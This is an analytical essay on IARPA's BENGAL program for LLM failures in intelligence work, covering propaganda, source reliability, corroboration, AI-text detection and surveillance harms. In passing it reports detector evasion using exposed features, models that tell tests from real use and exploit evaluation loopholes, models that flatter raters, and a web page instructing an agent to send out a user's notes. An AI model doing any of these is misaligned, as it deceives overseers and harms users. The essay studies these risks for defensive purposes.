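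In August 2026, the same two researchers reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. But *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026) attributes most of that gap to the Chinese chatbots declining to answer. A refusal leaves an analyst uninformed, which is usually less harmful than a confident false answer.

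The testers chose questions about known falsehoods, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbot answers in general contain propaganda. A Google spokesperson made this objection to NPR, calling the queries "rare". The objection is fair for ordinary users, but an analyst studying foreign influence campaigns would routinely ask such questions.

Trends are also hard to interpret. NewsGuard's general tests cover false claims in the news, not just state propaganda. The failure rate in these tests rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent a year later, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and was just over 28 percent in January 2026, according to *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each test uses claims that are current at the time, so some of the change may come from the claims rather than the chatbots.

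### Rating the source and the information

Intelligence services have long rated a source separately from what it reports. On the Admiralty scale, named after the department that ran the British navy, a letter rates the source and a number rates the information. NATO countries use several versions, with wording close to this:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
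| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth unknown |

If a habitual liar reports that a bridge has collapsed and other sources confirm it, the report is rated E1. If a usually reliable officer passes on a rumor that contradicts everything else the analyst knows, it is rated B5. A single score would hide the difference between these cases. F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a rating, so they shouldn't be treated as the lowest ratings. Software that converted the letters A to F to scores from 6 down to 1 would wrongly rank every new source below a known liar.

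LLMs make similar judgments when they answer from conflicting documents. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory records about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to a fictional source. Overall, the models favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

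This ranking is sensible for a town's population or a building's height, but it would be dangerous if a ministry denied a massacre that a villager had filmed. Most of the models also rarely chose "can't be answered" when given that option, even though nothing in the records showed which was right.

Asking a model to rate its sources doesn't reliably show how it uses them. Schuster and colleagues compared models' ratings with their behavior in 195 combinations of models and source types. In 38 of them, the model rated one kind of source more credible but favored the other kind when their records conflicted. An agency would have to test both how a model rates sources and how it handles conflicting reports.

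Researchers often check models' ratings of news outlets against those of NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) did this for 2,302 outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied how models that process both images and text judge eight news brands. It used Media Bias/Fact Check as its standard but cautions that the site's ratings are contested and centered on the English-speaking world. A model that matched those ratings perfectly would have learned one organization's standards, which may be of little help in judging a radio station in the Sahel.

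*Brand-as-Memory* also warns that someone could exploit a model's trust in a brand to make false content seem credible. Something similar happened in NPR's test, when Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. An accurate rating of *Le Point* would have made this error worse, so a tool has to check that a report comes from the source it names before using that source's rating.

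### Two reports or one?

IARPA also asked for ways to measure corroboration, meaning how much one source's report supports another's. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a general has been arrested, which is odds of 1 to 4. A newspaper then reports the arrest, and the analyst judges from its record that it would be four times as likely to print this story if the arrest had happened as if it hadn't. The report therefore multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them 4 to 4, or a 50 percent probability.

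A second newspaper, equally reliable, then reports the arrest too. If it found out independently, the odds rise to 16 to 4, or 80 percent. But if it just copied the first newspaper, it would have printed the story whether or not the arrest had happened. Its report multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 50 percent. In general,

new odds = old odds × P(report | true, earlier reports) / P(report | false, earlier reports)

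The words "earlier reports" matter because, once the analyst knows about the first article, a pure copy is equally likely in both cases and adds no evidence. Many real reports are only partly copied. If the second newspaper also called a colleague of the general, its article might double the odds, which would give a probability of 67 percent.

Tracing copies therefore matters more than counting reports. Software that treated ten copies as ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 4¹⁰ and put them at about 262,000 to 1, when the evidence supports only even odds. One more independent witness would help the analyst more than a thousand more copies. A network of 150 websites that republish the same material can easily mislead anyone who only counts reports.

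Lin and Blachez describe one such case, a false story that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Asked in Mandarin, Mistral's chatbot confirmed that millions had signed, "according to multiple media reports", and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. DeepSeek cited Sputnik, which the Russian state owns. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews. According to a French government agency, Chinese state media employees run AmigoNews and 12 other fake news sites. An analyst who compared the three answers might well think the outlets corroborated each other. In NPR's test, ChatGPT gave a much more useful answer, that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data.

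Repeating a claim sways LLMs even when the text shows that both copies come from the same source. Schuster and colleagues set one government record against a conflicting claim from a social media user, then repeated the user's claim from the same account. All 13 models switched to favoring the user's claim. The repetition shifted preferences by an average of 30 points, almost as much as a second copy from a different account (34 points). When the researchers named both accounts above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources, which is close to the opposite of what an analyst needs.

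Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence them helped, but not enough. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and didn't let the models reason before answering, so newer models that reason at length might do better. Deleting every duplicate is also unsafe, because two honest witnesses can report the same fact.

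Shared mistakes are a better sign of copying than shared facts. Two reporters who watched an arrest will agree on the date, but they are unlikely to misspell an officer's name in the same way. A tool could look for such errors, along with matching sentences, publication times and links. It would still miss the connection between two newspapers that interviewed the same mistaken neighbor and wrote entirely different articles.

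### Detecting AI-written text

LLMs make copies of a story harder to trace because they can reword it in many ways. Propagandists already use generative AI to produce more articles for at least one pro-Kremlin site, according to NPR. Readers probably won't notice that an LLM wrote them. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments and couldn't reliably distinguish news written by six LLMs from news written by humans.

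The BENGAL-supported paper by Dugan and colleagues, published in October 2026 with researchers from Google DeepMind, is about software that makes this distinction and shows its reasons. Its pipeline has four steps:

1. Train Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to tell AI-written text from human text.
2. Use sparse autoencoders to break the model's internal activity into many separate features, each active in only a small part of the text.
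3. Have another LLM write a short description of each feature, such as "the word 'thorough'". Keep only the features whose descriptions accurately predict where they are active.
4. Train a simple classifier that gives each remaining feature a weight and adds them up.

An auditor can then see which features led to a verdict and remove any that seem unfair or accidental. The researchers tested the method on English texts from COLING, a computational linguistics conference that had run a contest on AI detection. The test texts differed from the training texts. The paper gives AUC as a percentage, so guessing scores 50:

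| Detector | AUC | AI texts caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Readable features only | 95.3 | 89.2% |
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 85.6 | 53.2% |
| Stylistic baseline | 77.7 | 33.6% |

The best result came from a version that skipped the first step and took its features from the original Gemma model, before any training in AI detection. The version that followed all four steps scored 82.4, slightly below the neural detector it was built from, so the gain didn't come from making that detector readable. Dugan and colleagues suspect that ordinary training had already taught Gemma to represent the signs of AI writing, and that these held up better on unfamiliar text. The neural detector still scored higher on text similar to its training data, 99.8 against 96.9.

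Some of the features are oddly specific, such as double colons after bold headings, which in a collection of academic peer reviews appeared in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by humans. Such habits may disappear with the next model, but BENGAL requires methods that work across models and versions. The contest data included text from 41 models, which helps, but an agency would need to keep testing the detector on new models and in other languages.

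Readable features can also help someone evade the detector. When the researchers asked an LLM to make AI-written text sound more human, at most 8.7 percent of the texts passed as human. When they gave it the detector's list of active features and repeated the process three times, 60 to 100 percent passed. An agency could keep its list secret, but then outside experts couldn't audit the detector.

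AI authorship isn't evidence that a text is false. A Sudanese doctor might use an LLM to translate a true account of a hospital bombing, and a propagandist might write a false one by hand. If true and false reports are equally likely to be AI-written, learning that a report is AI-written doesn't change the odds that it's true. Loth and colleagues sensibly asked people about authorship and authenticity separately. A detector of AI-written text would be more useful for investigating where texts come from. If 40 local newspapers with supposedly separate staffs suddenly started publishing AI-written articles on the same subject, an analyst should check whether one organization was behind them.

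### When is a false report a lie?

IARPA's last and most ambitious request about sources was for "automated and explainable techniques for inferring source intentions". The farmer, the newspaper and the rebel officer could all write the same false sentence about the airfield, so an analyst can't tell from the sentence alone which of them is lying. To call a source deceptive, the analyst needs evidence that it believed something else and wanted to mislead its audience.

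A one-sided pattern of errors is good evidence of slant but fairly weak evidence of deceit. Suppose a newspaper makes ten errors about a war and all ten favor the government. If its errors were independent and equally likely to favor either side, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024, so accident is a poor explanation. But the editor may sincerely believe the army's statements, or may print them to stay out of prison. *TildeOpen LLM*'s point about Russian law applies here too, since a writer who repeats the only opinion the law allows may not be trying to fool anyone.

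Better evidence would be an internal message showing that the editor knew a story was false, or incompatible accounts of the same event written for different audiences. Refusing to correct an error after seeing proof is also evidence, but weaker, because people can be stubborn. Hidden ownership is strong evidence of an attempt to mislead readers about who is speaking. The French finding about AmigoNews is evidence of this kind, but it doesn't show that every article on the site is false.

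An LLM can find one-sided errors and contradictions by reading a newspaper's articles, but to make a good case for deceit it also needs evidence from outside them, such as ownership records, payments or intercepted messages. A tool could usefully collect such evidence, show which explanation each item supports, and leave the question open when the evidence fits more than one explanation.

The effect of a campaign is also a poor guide to its purpose. The low rates that Alyukov and colleagues found are consistent with the Pravda network trying to influence chatbots and mostly failing. Chinese state media can shift a model's answers even if its editors have never thought about LLMs. The American Sunlight Project's warning about the Pravda network's purpose therefore needs evidence about the network itself, such as whether it tries to attract human readers.

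An agency may ignore a valid warning if it mistakes an honest source for a deceptive one, or act on a lie if it trusts a source that is deceiving it. A model's biases could affect how it judges a source's intent. In experiments by Salnikov and colleagues, swapping country labels changed how GPT-4o-mini judged rival national accounts. A BENGAL team could test for this bias by giving its tool the same evidence twice, once about a Russian newspaper and once about a Canadian one, and checking whether it labels only the Russian newspaper deceptive.

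## How an intelligence agency's needs select the failures studied

BENGAL's topics all start from an analyst who might be misled or might reveal a secret. That is a natural starting point for IARPA, but it could skew what researchers learn about LLMs. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. BENGAL treats a failure as harmful when it gets in the way of an intelligence agency's mission.
2. BENGAL's money draws researchers toward those failures.
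3. Other funders don't make up the difference.

If all three premises are true, failures that mainly hurt other people get less study than they should. IARPA's documents support the premise about the mission fairly well, but the evidence for the other two is weaker.

### Whose harm counts

In *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)*, IARPA is concerned about bias because it misleads the user, hallucination because it causes "erroneous analysis and decision making", and leaks because they threaten national security. Bidders had to explain how their approach would help the intelligence community adopt generative AI safely. On the program's fact sheet, IARPA put its reasons for the research under the heading "Intelligence value".

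IARPA did say that it wanted LLM applications to avoid "toxic outputs" and that the government was interested in limiting hazardous uses of LLMs by malicious people. Neither of these broader concerns got its own topic, though detecting users who are after a secret covers a small part of the second. McKinnon also told bidders to get approval or a waiver from an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, but this doesn't require anyone to study how the finished tool will affect people.

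A list written for all kinds of organizations looks quite different. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They line up with BENGAL roughly like this:

| NIST's risk | Closest match in BENGAL |
|---|---|
| Confabulation | Hallucination |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Bias that misleads an analyst |
| Data privacy | Leaks of sensitive information |
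| Information integrity | Unreliable and poisoned sources |
| Information security | Poisoned training data, but not AI-assisted hacking |
| Value chain and component integration | Behavior a designer hid in a model, but not the vetting of suppliers |
| Human-AI configuration | Analysts' blind spots, but not over-reliance on AI |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | A mention of "toxic outputs" |
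| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None |
| Environmental impacts | None |
| Intellectual property | None |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | None |

Four of NIST's risks match a BENGAL topic well, three partly overlap with one, and five are missing or nearly missing. Even the good matches differ in who is harmed. NIST's privacy risk is mostly about people whose health or location data leaks, while BENGAL's is about an agency that loses a source. NIST's bias risk includes discrimination, which BENGAL covers only if it also misinforms the analyst.

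IARPA limited BENGAL to subjects that no current or emerging government program addressed, so some risks may be missing because another office was already addressing them.

Civilian lists also omit some risks. NIST included only risks with existing evidence and set aside speculative ones from more advanced systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, instead covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. Its eight risks include reliability, influence and manipulation, and loss of control. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the new one leaves these to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. This leading civilian review therefore no longer covered bias, a subject on which IARPA was funding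 research.

### What an intelligence agency notices

The agency's needs add some problems to the program that deserve more attention elsewhere. The best example is probably a model's failure to make useful inferences. NIST warns that an invented detail in a summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis the records clearly point to could hurt the patient just as much, but NIST's definition of confabulation doesn't cover that error. IARPA included it because an analyst's job is to draw conclusions.

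Aggregation is less distinctive, because NIST's privacy risk already includes de-anonymization, in which someone combines separate facts to identify a person. IARPA applies the same idea to any secret, including the location of a factory. IARPA's interest in what a source intends goes further beyond NIST's list. NIST's working group focused partly on content provenance, or where content came from. Knowing that a video came from a ministry helps an analyst, but it doesn't show whether the ministry believes the claims in the video.

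IARPA's suspicion of the models themselves also suggests that research done for a mission can be useful outside it. In 2023, McKinnon warned that LLMs might conceal threats from their users, and IARPA wanted to know whether a designer had built in hidden behavior. This is close to a central worry in AI safety, that a model may behave well in tests and differently in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. An intelligence agency expects infiltrators, so it had good reason to look for such behavior early. A tool that detects a chatbot coaxing secrets out of an officer might also help protect a bank customer's financial details.

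IARPA missed at least one risk on NIST's list that should worry an intelligence agency: "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organizations use the same model and therefore fail together. Suppose three agencies each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging whether a country is about to invade. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If all three rely on the same model and repeat its errors, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. A president who hears the same answer from all three would be far too confident in it. IARPA asked for LLMs that can offer several perspectives, which might help each analyst, but it didn't ask what happens when every agency uses the same LLM.

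### People outside the analyst's office

BENGAL's most serious omission is harm to people under surveillance. Its work on hallucination should protect some of them, since an invented detail can put an innocent person under suspicion. But an agency that measures harm only by its own mission will still tolerate too many such errors.

Suppose software reads intercepted messages and flags people who may be smuggling weapons. Let p be the probability that a person is a smuggler, M the cost of missing a smuggler and F the cost of flagging an innocent person. Flagging is worthwhile if

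p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If the agency counts only the analyst's wasted hour, M might be 99 times F, and the agency should flag anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of being a smuggler. If it also counts a canceled visa or a raid on the wrong house, M might be only 4 times F, and the threshold rises to 20 percent. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a BENGAL team could measure its error rates perfectly without giving a reason to prefer the higher threshold.

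Accurate output can also do harm. An LLM might correctly identify an anonymous dissident from a few harmless details. This helps the analyst, but the dissident may go to prison if the agency shares the name with a government that persecutes its critics. BENGAL's definitions don't count this as a failure unless the agency meant to keep the name secret.

BENGAL also leaves out pressure to please policymakers. Suppose officials rate the assessments they receive, and an agency uses the ratings to train its LLM. Officials will tend to give better ratings to conclusions they like. If they favor sanctions, the model may learn to lead with evidence that sanctions are working and put the contrary evidence on the last page, and every sentence could still have a source.

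Political pressure acts on people, but it also becomes part of a model once an agency trains the model on its readers' reactions, so it is relevant to a program about LLMs. IARPA's list of biases was open-ended, so a team could have proposed this project, but the suggested subtopics covered the analyst's blind spots rather than the reader's preferences.

### The formal exclusions

The draft rules also put several kinds of research out of scope:

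| Excluded | What this probably discourages |
|---|---|
| Approaches that don't work across LLMs and their versions | A close study of one model |
| Integrating or engineering existing approaches | A study of how a whole system fails in use |
| Cybersecurity that isn't mainly about LLMs | General network security |
| Research that won't produce a working prototype | Theory, surveys and interviews with analysts |
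| Approaches that need classified data | Tests on real intelligence |
| Resubmissions of work another federal agency already funds | Paying twice for the same project |

IARPA separately excluded research that would mainly produce gradual improvements, which makes it hard to get funding to repeat someone else's experiment. The final list may differ from the draft because, according to the notice *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) Targeted Super Seedling* (2023), IARPA revised the technical section five days after publishing the solicitation.

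These rules don't bar research on surveillance or political pressure, and IARPA's choice of topics did much more to exclude it. But the requirement to build a prototype makes such research harder to propose. The best way to find out whether analysts trust LLMs too much may be to watch analysts work for six months, which would produce a finding but no software. The requirement also fits poorly with IARPA's own invitation to study whether hallucination is inevitable, since that research might produce a proof instead of a prototype.

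Excluding systems integration made it harder to propose research on failures like the false report about the Chinese ship. That report came from a chain of steps, and improving the model would have addressed only some of them. A bidder who wanted to study the whole chain would have had to show that the project was more than engineering.

### Did the money change anyone's research?

IARPA's application process favored researchers who were already working on these problems. IARPA asked bidders to describe similar past and present work in their white papers. The defense contractor BlueHalo mentioned in a short pitch for BENGAL that it was already working on five IARPA programs. It isn't known to have won BENGAL funding, but the pitch shows what bidders thought would impress the agency.

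The University of Pennsylvania's paper on detecting AI-written text looks like a continuation of earlier work. Dugan and colleagues cite a shared benchmark for AI-text detectors that several researchers at the university published in 2024, and a detection contest that Dugan helped run in 2025. Their BENGAL contract number contains "26", which indicates fiscal year 2026 in the federal numbering system. The introduction gives student essays, peer review, job applications and online moderation as reasons for the research, and doesn't mention intelligence analysis. A DARPA program also paid for part of the research. IARPA's rule against resubmissions stops a team from selling the same project twice, but still lets it continue a line of research with new money.

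The evidence from CEDAR is more mixed. McKeown was already well known for research on automatic summarization, Hakkani-Tur for dialogue systems and Ji for extracting information from text. The project covers much the same topics, but Adams describes its focus as reducing hallucination while "preserving implicit inferences", which is very close to IARPA's description of the problem. IARPA may have led these researchers to ask a different question within their existing field.

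The limit of $4 million per team over two years, or $2 million a year, is generous for a university. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of US computer science, typically gives each of its national AI research institutes about $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year. A BENGAL team at the limit would get about half an institute's annual budget. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, that could pay for 20 students. Students often spend their careers on the kind of problem they started with.

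It is a tiny amount by industry standards. AI developers have announced data-center investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. BENGAL can influence a few university groups but can do little to set the field's agenda.

Intelligence agencies may have more influence through testing. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, has a key role in the government's new voluntary program for testing AI models. A developer that expects the NSA to examine its next model has a reason to work on whatever the NSA checks. The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, so outsiders can't easily tell how large this effect is.

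Only two teams are confirmed, which is too few to say much about BENGAL's average effect. Public information suggests that IARPA mostly paid for research already under way and sometimes gave it a new emphasis.

### Who pays for the rest

The review by Ghosh and Wilson showed that academic research on bias had concentrated on gender and paid much less attention to nationality, which matters more to an analyst. Money from an intelligence agency makes this research more balanced, which is nearly the opposite of the feared neglect.

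Civilian funders support research on AI systems that escape their operators' control, even if BENGAL ignores the subject. In 2023, the NSF began funding work on the safety of systems that learn, with support from Open Philanthropy. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on AI alignment.

A foundation could pay for a study of errors in LLM summaries, but it would have much more trouble studying the people whom intelligence agencies watch, because it couldn't buy the agencies' own summaries, the names of the people in them or a record of what happened to those people. The main obstacle is secrecy, which a larger civilian budget wouldn't remove. Inspectors general and congressional committees with access to the records could do some of this research.

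Pressure to please policymakers is easier to study from outside an intelligence agency. Researchers could invent officials with known preferences, have them rate assessments written from public documents, train a model on the ratings and check whether its conclusions change. Plenty of research already covers models that flatter their users. This experiment would extend it to a reader who never talks to the model, and any funder could pay for it.

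### Should researchers take the money?

McKinnon's main argument for BENGAL was that agencies would use LLMs anyway. He told IARPA that this might be "disconcerting to some", but that without ways to adopt the technology safely, the IC would miss chances to do its job much better. Hansen reported that Muller, then IARPA's director, asked at a 2024 conference how anyone could trust AI when human lives were on the line.

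Researchers also benefit from working with a customer that insists on attribution, calibrated uncertainty and sound inference all at once, as few users do. Independent evaluators check a team's results before IARPA accepts them, a step most academic papers never go through. Some of the work is also public. Dugan and colleagues released their code and trained models, so people who distrust intelligence agencies can inspect and use them.

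That openness covers the method but not its use. IARPA wrote in the same 2023 article that how agencies used BENGAL's technology would "be up to them". Researchers who publish every detail of a tool may never learn whether an agency used it to check a summary or to choose a target.

Several of BENGAL's methods could also help with surveillance. Software that finds which harmless facts reveal a secret could also find which facts identify a person. IARPA wanted ways to judge the reliability and intentions of "individual content producers from around the world", a description that covers ordinary people who post videos as well as foreign propagandists. Some potential bidders already sold related products. Two Six Technologies' *IARPA BENGAL Proposers Day* (2023) advertised a tool for detecting censorship and propaganda by foreign governments, and a platform that combined "persistent passive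 data collection" with audience engagement. The company isn't known to have received BENGAL money, but its slides show how closely defending against manipulation can be related to collecting data on people and trying to influence them.

One could reply that nearly any useful research on language has the same problem, whoever pays for it. Dugan and colleagues' detector would work equally well for a university or a spy agency even if Google had been its only sponsor. This reply is good for methods that researchers would have developed anyway, but weaker for requests that only an intelligence agency would make, such as inferring the intentions of individual sources.

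Others object to the way governments and companies define safety. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies and safety organizations were using talk of an arms race to justify lower safety standards for military AI. BENGAL's documents give this objection some support, though Khlaaf and West weren't writing about the program. IARPA introduced the program by describing its goal of "an overwhelming intelligence advantage", and it mostly used "safe" to mean safe for the agency to use.

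The disagreement depends largely on what agencies would do without the research. If they would deploy flawed LLMs regardless, making the LLMs more reliable reduces harm, including to people under surveillance. If the flaws are keeping agencies from deploying LLMs, fixing them will lead to more surveillance. McKinnon's slides support the second possibility, since they describe vulnerabilities as preventing safe adoption. Later events favor the first, since the CIA's Osiris system was in wide use before any BENGAL team is known to have delivered software. Better tools could still expand that use.

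Funding the research jointly with a civilian agency may be a partial remedy. The Pentagon did this with some of the research in Minerva, its social science program. In 2008, Setha Low, then president of the American Anthropological Association, asked the government to send Minerva's money through civilian agencies such as the NSF, and the Pentagon and the NSF then agreed to the joint funding. A similar arrangement for research on LLMs would let civilian reviewers add harms that an intelligence agency overlooks to those studied, but it would not give them control over how agencies use the results.

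### From summaries to agents

BENGAL's designers mostly pictured an analyst who reads what an LLM writes. By 2026, agencies also wanted agents, which are LLM-based systems that plan a task, use tools and act with little supervision. COSMIC, one of the research programs IARPA released that April, seeks an agent that can answer intelligence questions using commercial satellite data and open-source information (Smith, 2026, *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*). The NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would help analysts do work that takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Collins (2026, *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*) wrote that agents were becoming the intelligence community's most critical new capability, but the article appeared in a trade publication for contractors,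 many of whom want to sell agents.

AI agents have changed quickly within the year. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They concluded that agents complemented workers rather than replacing them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. By December, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

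All four of BENGAL's topics still matter for agents, but agents fail differently from chatbots. When a chatbot invents a date, the analyst has a chance to notice it. An agent may use the date to choose which satellite images to open, and the analyst sees only the conclusion. If an agent takes 50 steps, has a 2 percent chance of an error at each one, and never corrects itself, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Agents do correct some mistakes, but Bengio and colleagues found that agents still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks.

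Agents also change how secrets can leak. IARPA wanted to estimate from a series of questions whether a user was after a secret. With an agent, the user might ask one innocent question about a country's ports, and the agent might then run 200 searches and include the location of a missile factory in its answer. The leak couldn't be predicted from the user's question, because the agent gathered and combined the information itself.

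Poisoned sources also become more dangerous when a model acts as an agent. BENGAL's topic on such sources concerns whether to believe them, but an attacker can also hide an instruction in a web page, such as an order to send the user's notes to an outside address. An agent might rate the page as completely unreliable and still follow the instruction, so the agency also has to limit what outside text can make an agent do.

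BENGAL has no topic on an AI agent's permissions, irreversible actions, or how a person should supervise hundreds of steps. IARPA deserves little blame for this, since agents were a minor concern in October 2023. The following year, though, Muller predicted that contests between spies would become contests between AI systems. Bennet (2026) reported in *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* that, in August 2026, intelligence agencies' chief information officers were warning about cyberattackers' use of autonomous agents. An agency's own agents could also do damage without any attacker.

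Because teams define their own projects, they can adapt to some of this. CEDAR's plan to simulate outcomes before a model acts, and its work on controlling what a model keeps in memory, would be useful for AI agents. The rule against systems integration is a bigger obstacle, since many of an agent's failures involve the tools and permissions around the model. IARPA's new marketplace for finished products is a faster way to get help. It has a special focus on cyber and AI security and will accept submissions until July 2027, according to *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026). Agencies can choose from offers that IARPA has already vetted, which could get them a defense for their AI agents within months. But companies will offer what they already know how to build, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent won't obey a malicious web page.
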